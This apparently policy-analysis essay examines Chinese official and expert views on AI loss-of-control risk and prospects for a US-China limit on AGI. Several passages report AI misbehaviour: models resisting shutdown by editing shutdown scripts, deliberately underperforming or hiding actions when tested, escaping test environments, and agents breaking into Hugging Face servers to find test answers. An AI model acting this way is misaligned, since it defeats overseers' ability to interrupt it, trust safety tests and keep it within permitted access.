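The most detailed official account of the danger is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China has updated every September since 2024. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body.

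TC260 wrote the first version, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers. The Straits Times reports that it already contained a loss-of-control scenario. Version 1.0 could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

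In 2025 the committee revised the scenario so that AI might first undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, and then acquire resources and seek power. The committee also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and principles for grading risks by severity, the latter according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Experts writing on the CAC's website were blunter about the framework's purpose. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote that it guards national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

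By September 2026, TC260 could cite real incidents. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refused to stop when users told them to, and that edited or disabled the shutdown script to continue their tasks. Some models noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour could make it harder to interrupt a model or to trust the results of safety tests.

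The preface goes further, describing AI as showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves and so speed up their own progress. It urges vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

But the same document calls innovation the "first priority". It promises developers regulatory "sandboxes", controlled settings where they can experiment and make mistakes. It also proposes to study common rules for catastrophic risks.

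新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) (roughly, "AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") reports that two bodies under the CAC helped to write the framework, so it is probably close to the regulator's own view. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state television programme *新闻1+1* (2026) ("News 1+1") that the framework is guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they judge a company. Companies therefore have a reason to follow it even though it is not law.

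Officials presented version 3.0 to the public in more routine terms. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) (roughly, "What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), a CAC official worried about contaminated training data and back doors in open-source software. Another expert explained that companies would test their own systems, outsiders would verify the results and regulators would make spot checks. Nobody in the news report mentioned AI that improves itself or threatens human survival.

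### Rules for AI agents

The CAC has been more practical about agents. In May 2026, it and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers to get better at discovering improper behaviour by an agent, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over decisions an agent makes by itself.

The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Because it appears beside those risks, the phrase probably covers failures far less serious than human extinction, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or spending someone's money. Still, being able to notice, interrupt and reverse an agent's actions would also help with a more dangerous system, as long as it didn't resist.

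Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and include the expectation that independent researchers will test open models.

China's binding rules have dealt with more ordinary problems than loss of control. Interim measures on AI services that imitate humans took effect in mid-July 2026, as the industry bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (roughly, "Cyber industry weekly", 2026) noted. A broader AI law may follow. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into such a law.

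### The *Qiushi* essay

The starkest warning in a party publication appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, in Qing Yuan's long essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). One paragraph covers risks that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. According to the essay, it is more alarming still that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect during an "intelligence explosion", and that there might even be major risks to human survival.

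The Chinese term, 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), is slightly ambiguous. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as "intelligence burst", which could mean a period of rapid progress. The technical meaning, "intelligence explosion", seems more likely here because the rest of the sentence closely follows the usual Western argument about one.

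Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie study of the 2025 framework, says the essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also gives a more cautious reading, that the essay expresses the journal's own view and doesn't signal a change of policy.

Most of the essay supports the cautious reading. The warning takes up one sentence. The essay spends much longer on inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It also criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations.

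The essay's remedies are mild. The author recommends starting with subjects of low political sensitivity, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, and building trust from there. The author also wants industry to have reasonable room to experiment and governments to draw red lines, but does not say where those lines should be.

*Qiushi*'s website published the sentence again on 27 November, in an extract about the challenges of governing AI, so it was not a slip. TC260 had described a similar scenario in a technical document two years earlier, but in November the idea reached a new audience through *Qiushi*, the journal that guides party officials' thinking.

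In July, the website had already published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?", 2026), which discussed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The agents were taking a hacking test and inferred that the company's servers might hold material about it. Zhong compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers. He accepts that loss of control is a real risk and blames the American preference for markets over safety, but insists that refusing to develop AI is by no means the answer.

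### Ministers and diplomats

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, heads China's main civilian intelligence service. In an essay published on 13 September 2026, he warned that China's critical infrastructure could be in serious danger from two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Anthropic's Mythos, and he called for much stronger AI security. Two days later, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Thorbecke argued that Beijing's more immediate fear is of people using AI to tear society apart, rather than of rogue agents killing everyone.

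Economic officials and diplomats have spoken in more general terms. In June 2026 Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at the state planning agency, said that China would do more to prevent AI risks and explore cooperation on regulating AI. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

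MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects older statements by Chinese officials. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that humanity must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Having that ability is compatible with developing AI quickly until something goes wrong.

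MIRI wants a halt, and the quotations in its memo favor that position. The memo quotes Xi up to the words "always under human control" but leaves out both his first point, on growth, and his next sentence, the complaint about overstretching national security. The memo is good evidence that senior Chinese officials talk about losing control of AI, but a poor guide to how much attention they give it.

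### The scientists

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, makes the plainest case for slowing down. In January 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the party's newspaper, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), roughly "Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence". China Daily published English excerpts in *Superintelligence development* (2026).

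Zeng treats AGI as an information-processing tool and superintelligence as something more like a living being, whose thoughts people might not understand and whose actions would be harder to control. He thinks the usual way of giving AI human values, training it on people's reactions to its answers, will probably fail with a superintelligence. He would rather humanity "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety. The Chinese text in 人民日报 (2026) (People's Daily) describes the slowdown just as mildly but the alternative more harshly, as a danger from which humanity could never recover.

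People's Daily printed this, so it is a permitted opinion, but China Daily added a note that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng has also gone much further than any official. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and told the Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term.

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, warned in 2025 that models would "deceive people" once they became intelligent enough, and called for attention to existential risks. In April 2026 he met Western colleagues in London, where the scientists signed a joint statement on a different danger, AI-driven attacks. They warned that groups with limited technical skill might acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*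 (2026) (roughly, "Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society").

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua who has chaired a national expert committee on AI governance, is the closest of the three to government. According to CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University, he went on state television after Xi's July speech to endorse the four questions Xi had posed about AI, including how people should get along with thinking machines. In April he had told a panel with Bernie Sanders that existing agreements on AI were "fragmented" and less effective than they should be.

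All three men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as China's own AI safety institute. MIRI dates it to June 2025, although it had already presented itself abroad around the Paris AI summit that February. The association brings together universities and research institutes and has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Its leaders have prestige and access, but none of them runs a ministry or a regulator. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024.

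Chinese academics, who are further from power, discuss superintelligence quite freely. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an existential risk and proposes contracts between humans and machines. Tang Shiqi, a dean at Peking University, wrote in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* (roughly, "Answering the questions AI poses to our times", 2026) that humans cannot choose to submit to rule by AI. He left open whether machines would always lag behind people in intuition, morality and feeling. His essay appeared in a provincial party journal, so the subject is evidently not taboo.

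### Four meanings of "control"

Xi's phrase "always under human control" is about control over machines, as are version 3.0's examples of models that sabotage their own shutdown and the sentence in *Qiushi* about AI with unexpected goals. This meaning of control is the closest to the Western debate, and the only one that gives China much reason to limit AGI itself.

Version 3.0 also warns that false or biased training data could upset a model's alignment with values and lead it to produce illegal information, which in China includes political content the party bans. Since 2023, binding rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Sheehan and Singer note the party's "unwavering focus" on information content. An obedient model that accurately described the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would fail a Chinese test for content, even though it would pass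 a Western test for loss of control.

Chen Yixin's essay is about security against foreign AI. The framework similarly warns that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Xi's second point is headed "secure and controllable", a phrase Chinese officials used long before chatbots for technology that foreigners could not spy through, sabotage or withhold. China can get this kind of control by building more of its own AI, so wanting it is a reason to speed up AI development.

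Control can also mean stopping people from misusing AI. Xi mentioned "abuses and malicious use" in the same sentence as human control. In March 2026 a Tsinghua research centre published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (roughly, "Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its impact on international security"), which is entirely about terrorists and criminal gangs. It followed talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and another foreign organisation. Restricting access to models would reduce the danger of misuse without a limit on AGI.

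The Chinese language makes the meanings harder to separate. The word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to decide whether a passage is about AI malfunctions or hostile attacks. 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control", can describe anything from a misbehaving agent to an AI that threatens human survival. Official documents use 失控 often, but readers need the surrounding sentences to tell which risk it refers to.

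### What no official has proposed

None of these leaders, ministers or regulators has called for halting or even slowing AI development. The closest any party newspaper has come is Zeng's remark about slowing down a bit, and he was speaking as a scientist. When Anthropic proposed a slowdown in September 2026, the state-run Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic.

Chinese leaders and regulators have not proposed a limit on what AI systems companies may train. TC260 wants to grade AI systems by where they are used, how intelligent they are and how widely they are used, and to match safety measures to the grade. A regulator could use the intelligence criterion to set a limit on AGI, but the committee presents the grading as a way to support innovation by managing risk.

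Chinese companies are meanwhile pursuing the kind of self-improving AI that the preface to version 3.0 warns about. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The preface calls for vigilance about such systems but not for a halt to building them.

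## Whether caution would lead China to accept limits

Some Western observers expect Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI to show restraint in developing it. They reason that the Communist Party tolerates no rival power at home, so it should not want to build one.

### The party-control argument

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, makes the boldest version of this argument. His institute published the open letter for a pause that Zeng Yi signed in 2023. In CNBC's *China's AI balancing act*, Tegmark said that people are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States did not exist, because it wants above all to stay in control. He expects China and the United States each to stop their own companies from building uncontrollable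 AGI, and then to press the rest of the world to join a moratorium.

If Tegmark is right, Beijing would readily accept a limit and might not even need one. Amodei relies on the same idea when he hopes that China will slow its own AI development for fear of what AI could do to the party.

Tegmark's evidence is a story he heard from Elon Musk. In early 2023, Musk apparently told senior Chinese officials that if anyone built AGI in China, a superintelligence would run the country instead of the Communist Party. Some of them had never thought of this, and Tegmark says China issued its first AI regulations within a month. That timing is doubtful, because China had regulated recommendation algorithms since 2022 and published a draft of its rules on generative AI in April 2023, seven weeks before Musk visited Beijing. Those rules mostly govern what chatbots may say and don't stop a company from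 building AGI.

For the argument to work, China's leaders would have to expect AGI fairly soon and believe they couldn't control it. They would also have to prefer giving up AGI to risking that a rival gets it.

### Whether Beijing expects AGI

In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Douthat (2026) interviewed Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who doubts that Beijing is "AGI pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming. Chan thinks Chinese leaders see AI much as they saw the internet, as something to build into schools, hospitals and government services. China's workforce is shrinking and young people don't want factory jobs, so robots that keep the factories running matter more to the government than a "machine god".

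Kyle Chan's best evidence is that Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chip industry, even though Washington had allowed the sale and Chinese AI companies badly wanted them. A government racing to build AGI would have bought as many as it could before Washington changed its mind.

However, Chinese companies had another source of good chips. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say they heard at July's World AI Conference in Shanghai that Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they used through partners abroad. Beijing gave up little by refusing the H200 while developers had this access. The American rule of November 2026 makes the access much harder to get, so if Beijing still refuses the H200 in 2027, that will be stronger evidence that it isn't in a hurry.

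People in Chinese AI laboratories seem to believe in AGI more than officials do. Graylin and colleagues found that they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several, with little interest in godlike AI. But most people in the United States define AGI the same way. A company can dismiss talk of superintelligence and still build a system that can take over AI research, and some Chinese developers openly want AI that improves itself.

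Kyle Chan is probably right about the government's motives, but they are less reassuring than they sound, because an agent that can do a programmer's job for a month is both a useful application and a large step towards AGI. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a forum post, collects older predictions that now look wrong, including one that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete in building AGI.

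Leaders who do not expect AGI have no reason to fear it, so they lack the motive that Tegmark's argument relies on. They might still sign a ban on superintelligence, since they would give up little by doing so. They would have less reason to accept a compute ceiling as low as MIRI's, because it would rule out better models for factories and offices, and they would see no danger that justified giving those up.

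### Whether Beijing thinks AGI is uncontrollable

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told CNBC that she would not count on China to limit its AI out of fear that the Communist Party could lose power. Similar predictions about the internet all proved false. She expects China to try to dominate AGI while setting rules that restrict what AGI may do inside the country.

Party leaders were told that the internet would end their rule, but they censored it and became richer and more powerful with its help. That experience is a poor guide to whether a superintelligence would obey, since the internet has no goals of its own, but it is a better guide to how the leaders think.

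*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) shows similar confidence. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the state security ministry, and wrote the article after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. Li accepts that AI is developing faster than governments can regulate it, but blames the American habit of leaving technology to private companies. Li thinks China can do better because of its ability to mobilise resources. Someone who thinks this way will see the danger as a reason to strengthen state control over AI companies rather than to stop them.

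Alvin Graylin found that safety at Chinese laboratories mainly means obeying the government's content rules, and that few of them give much priority to loss of control. But Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thinks Chinese views on safety have changed a great deal in a year, and he praises the Shanghai AI Laboratory's ability to test advanced models. He saw little public evidence, however, that the laboratory could legally demand access to a company's model before its release. So the Chinese researchers who worry most about loss of control probably can't make a company stop, even though they can measure the danger.

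### Whether Beijing would give up AGI alone

If China's leaders did become convinced that AGI would escape everyone's control, they would have a reason to want both China and the United States to stop developing it, but no reason to stop first. If China stopped alone, American companies would carry on, and an uncontrollable American system would end party rule just as surely as a Chinese one.

Some people building Chinese AI reason this way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year. He wrote that if he slowed down, other companies' models would destroy his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which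 he compared to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Liu is one employee, but readers on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and several large Chinese news outlets covered the post sympathetically. His reasoning mirrors the American claim that if America doesn't build AGI, China will. The party-control argument therefore fails as a prediction that China will stop on its own, but it still gives Beijing a possible reason to value a limit on both countries, provided its leaders come to fear AGI enough that cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

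### The objection that caution is cheap

In the thread started by DMMF, a commenter who had spent almost a decade in China dismissed the government's caution as "sour grapes" and "completely costless" for a country so far behind. The commenter predicted that if China were closer to AGI, it would promise to lead the world into a prosperous future full of AGI.

China is now much closer, and the prediction looks about half right. In July 2026 Xi did call AI a historic opportunity and offer to share its benefits with the world. But official warnings also became more detailed and more alarming as Chinese models improved, contrary to what the commenter expected. This doesn't show whether the warnings have changed what China does.

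Chinese commentators make the same objection to American warnings. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that countries now compete to define the danger. When Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, they draw attention to Silicon Valley's products and make its companies seem essential to any solution. Dong expects each government to prefer the definition that suits it, though she does not conclude that the risk is imaginary. China prefers to call AI safety a "global public good", which suits it because that gives every country a say in what American companies do.

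China's industrial policy is better evidence than its speeches, and it favours rapid AI development. According to Graylin and colleagues, local governments offer AI companies office space, computing power and meetings with city and provincial leaders. Those leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A mayor therefore has much more reason to attract a frontier laboratory than to ask whether it can control its models. The state also owns part of DeepSeek, whose value depends partly on the expectation of long-term government support.

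The government also encourages companies to publish their models' weights. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the same report, considers openness a long-term strategy for winning customers and influence abroad. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a government that was seriously afraid of losing control of AI would at least hesitate to encourage their release. The heads of several laboratories said in July that officials had not pressured them to keep their weights private.

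### The Global Times and the slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown in AI. Two days later the Global Times, a nationalist Chinese state newspaper, called it a "Cold War playbook" and claimed in an editorial that his real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026).

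The government took much the same position. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry saw the essay as more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry treated a company executive's blog post as though it were White House policy.

This reaction is weaker evidence against a deal than it seems, because Amodei had not proposed a slowdown by itself. In the same essay, he asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator interviewed by the Global Times, noticed the contradiction between Amodei's acceptance that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation and his wish to widen America's lead over China. A Chinese official could find that package insulting and still be interested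 in a limit that came with fairer terms.

The newspaper didn't deny the danger either. Its editorial warned that excluding China would "significantly increase the trial-and-error costs and risks of loss of control". Another Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), argued that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. Western supporters of an agreement make a similar argument.

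Still, neither the ministry nor the newspaper proposed a limit of its own. China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) states the milder official view in its title. Others didn't believe the Americans were sincere. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms expert Ma Jihua said that every American company wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

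Zhang thinks such disbelief is common among Chinese analysts. They study American companies' finances and look for a coordinated plot against China, so they overlook that many people in American AI sincerely believe what they say. If so, even an honest American warning may not make Chinese leaders much more afraid.

### What would count as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that shows a government's intentions because a government without those intentions would lose a lot by doing it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept a real limit on AGI. Beijing then does something that a willing government would certainly do, but that an unwilling one would do nine times out of ten. The observer should raise the estimate only to 32 per cent. If an unwilling government would have done it one time in ten, the observer should raise the estimate to 81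 per cent.

China's filing rules are nearly worthless as evidence that caution would lead it to accept limits, because a government racing towards AGI would also want to censor chatbots. Companies have to register AI models before offering them to the public, and developers complain that the rules are a burden. But Loke reports that the central government told regulators to keep their prohibitions narrow and not to deter innovation in good faith, and both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 were released under this system. The rules show that Beijing can keep a model from the Chinese public, but they don't limit what a company may train.

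Beijing accepts large losses to restrict technologies and businesses it considers harmful. It restricted video games and nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry, and Kyle Chan says it is now regulating AI boyfriends and girlfriends because it thinks they waste young people's time. It has done nothing comparable about AGI, which suggests that its leaders are not yet very afraid of it.

### The draft export controls

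The best candidate for a costly signal came on 16 October 2026, when China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (roughly, "No more running away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), China would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and powerful agents designed for defence, government or critical infrastructure.

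Companies would need permission to export the core technology of other advanced models. A model would count as advanced if its training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten best in the world. The draft also sets thresholds for agents, such as the ability to break a task into 20 or more steps and complete at least 90 per cent of them.

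The commerce ministry said that it wanted to keep AI under human control and prevent the technology from spreading improperly. These aims suggest caution, but the controls apply only when technology leaves China, so a Chinese company could still train a model of any size at home.

The exemptions are also hard to reconcile with a fear of dangerous models. Foreigners could keep using restricted models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and the ministry promised almost automatic licences for companies that want to publish more. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's strongest model, 19 days after the draft appeared.

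荣 offers a more convincing explanation. Manus, which had developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would make another such sale much harder because it covers transfers of technology to foreign owners. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) likewise said the aim was to stop core technology from leaving the country.

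Countries that are racing also impose such controls. In June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its most powerful models, but later lifted the restriction (Chan Ho-Him, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malware probably reflects a real fear of misuse, but China would give up little, since its own security services could keep using such tools.

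The draft could still help a negotiator. To enforce its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Chinese officials will need to know how much compute companies use for training. California's law on frontier models uses the same threshold. So regulators in both countries may soon be tracking training compute, which a limit on compute would restrict, even though China chose its threshold for a different purpose.

### Restrictions on China's strongest models

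Since June 2026, Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced AI. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options ranged from simple registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. As of July the government had not chosen one, and the October draft is much closer to the mild end.

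Keeping the best models at home would reduce the danger of misuse abroad. It would also be expensive, because Chinese customers pay little for AI that produces text and developers increasingly depend on foreign revenue. But a government that wanted to dominate others with AI would also keep its best models at home, so accepting the lost revenue wouldn't show whether Beijing was cautious or ambitious.

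A better signal would be a step that slows China's own progress and that foreigners can check. China could give the Shanghai AI Laboratory the legal power to halt a training run, and invite foreign researchers to watch it work. It could declare all its large AI data centres, or cap the size of training runs below what its companies can already manage. A cap far above their present ability wouldn't slow them, so it wouldn't be evidence of caution. China has done none of this. Neither has the United States, so a Chinese official could doubt Washington's caution on the same grounds.

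### What Beijing might ask for

Graylin ranked the requests he heard in Shanghai by how often and how strongly people made them. The most common was for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying for this, while Huawei has accepted that its listing is permanent. In October, the commerce ministry again publicly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

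Chinese contacts also wanted access to TSMC's factories. They thought this was more achievable than getting the most advanced chipmaking machines, and they expected China to need about five years to make usable machines itself. Several also argued that a laboratory short of compute will use what it has for training and cut back on safety testing. This is plausible, but their wish for more chips gave them a reason to argue it, and laboratories with plenty of chips have also cut corners on safety.

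These people were describing what would improve relations in general. They were not negotiating for the Chinese government or offering a limit on AGI in return. Their list is still a reasonable guide to what China would want in exchange for one. Under a treaty that left the chip controls untouched, China would give up a future advantage while the United States kept a present one.

Equal status would also matter to China. Its commerce ministry calls for cooperation based on "mutual respect, equality and mutual benefit", and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept American inspectors unless Chinese inspectors had the same rights in the United States. MIRI's draft already gives the two countries equal power over decisions.

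China would probably want a role for the United Nations. Several of Graylin's contacts told him, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. Schaefer had heard similar proposals from Chinese policymakers. A UN body could give other countries a reason to comply and make a deal look less like an American demand. But it would be slow to respond to cheating, so the United States and China would need to handle that themselves.

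The same contacts doubted that the United States would honour an agreement, so they would want the benefits to arrive before another president could withdraw from it.

### Why a freeze looks like permanent inferiority

If the United States and China both stopped training new models tomorrow, the United States would keep the better models and many more chips to run them on. Its models would be a few months ahead, but the gap in chips could matter more, because a country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model. Chinese leaders can regard both gaps as temporary during a race, but a freeze without an end date would make them permanent.

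The naval treaty of 1922, which MIRI cites as a successful precedent, shows the danger of unequal limits. It allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleship each for every three allowed Japan. Many Japanese officers found the ratio humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty expired two years later, and all three countries were soon building battleships again.

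A freeze could also protect the weaker country. If AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, an American lead of three months could become impossible to close, and China would be better off if both countries had stopped while it was only three months behind. This argument will persuade only those who expect such an acceleration. Loke believes Chinese leaders reject the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. If so, they would see little risk in continuing to race and much to lose by stopping.

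A deal could set the limit at the level of the best American models. American companies would immediately stop developing more capable models, while Chinese companies would continue for a few months until they caught up. After that, the limit could rise at the same rate for both countries, as in Plan A. The United States would lose its lead, which it might accept if it believed the next step was dangerous for everyone.

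The agreement could also let China buy more chips, provided they went into monitored data centres. Chinese developers would get the compute they want, and inspectors would know where it was. Washington could start smaller, for example by removing one or two companies from its lists on a trial basis and relisting them if China didn't meet its commitments. Graylin recommends such a trial. Sceptics reply that China would gain real capability in exchange for goodwill, and Graylin agrees with them about Beijing's motives. He would still accept a deal if it improved on the present situation and gave each country a new way to check on the other.

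However, these concessions would make a breakout harder to respond to. In Gan's model, a rival that is almost level and has plenty of chips needs much less time to get ahead, so the United States would be giving up some of its time to respond in exchange for China's consent. It could recover some of that time if the extra chips went to data centres outside China, but Beijing would then depend on other countries for computing power, which it meant to avoid by refusing the H200.

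## What the two governments have agreed and refused

Beijing's terms for a limit on AGI would matter once the two governments began to negotiate one, but they have not. They have talked about AI on and off since 2023 and have agreed on several smaller things, none of which restricts what either country may develop.

| Date | Result | Who announced it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Both, in a joint text | Nothing, it provides for talk |
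| May 2024 | Officials' talks in Geneva | Each government separately | Nothing, talk only |
| November 2024 | Humans to control the use of nuclear weapons | Both governments | Use |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | Nothing, they provide for talk |
| November 2026 | "Guardrails" for AI | Only the United States | Unknown |
| November 2026 | Humans to take part in military decisions | Only the United States | Use |

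### Before 2026

The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England, together with 26 other countries and the European Union. They accepted that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that people might have trouble controlling them. They promised to study these risks and keep meeting.

That consensus was hard to repeat. China did not join the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement but the United States refused.

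The Geneva talks lasted a day and produced no joint statement. By their own accounts, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments held no second round before President Joe Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in the same words. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. The agreement included no way to check compliance, and China probably gave up very little by making it, since there was no sign that it planned to let a machine control its nuclear missiles.

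### Beijing and Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). CGAIG, the Fudan University research centre, still valued the visit for moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. The American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure of the value of the new channels.

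Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the next talks in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the countries' first dialogue on AI, although the Geneva talks had come two years earlier. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of consultations on trade. Combining the two subjects puts AI in the hands of very senior negotiators who can also bargain over tariffs and chips, but a trade dispute over soybeans could then delay talks about loss of control.

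After the summit, each government published its own list of results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two passages on AI, which are almost identical. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". It also expected the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese list gives "in" November.

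The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) prints the full Chinese list, which does not include this agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects" the American choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The disagreement over a name is harmless, but it is a reason for caution whenever one government announces what the other has accepted.

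Each government attributed the view it preferred to the other. According to the Chinese account of the Oval Office meeting, quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published no account by the next morning. Hours before the meeting, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too.

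### The incident channel

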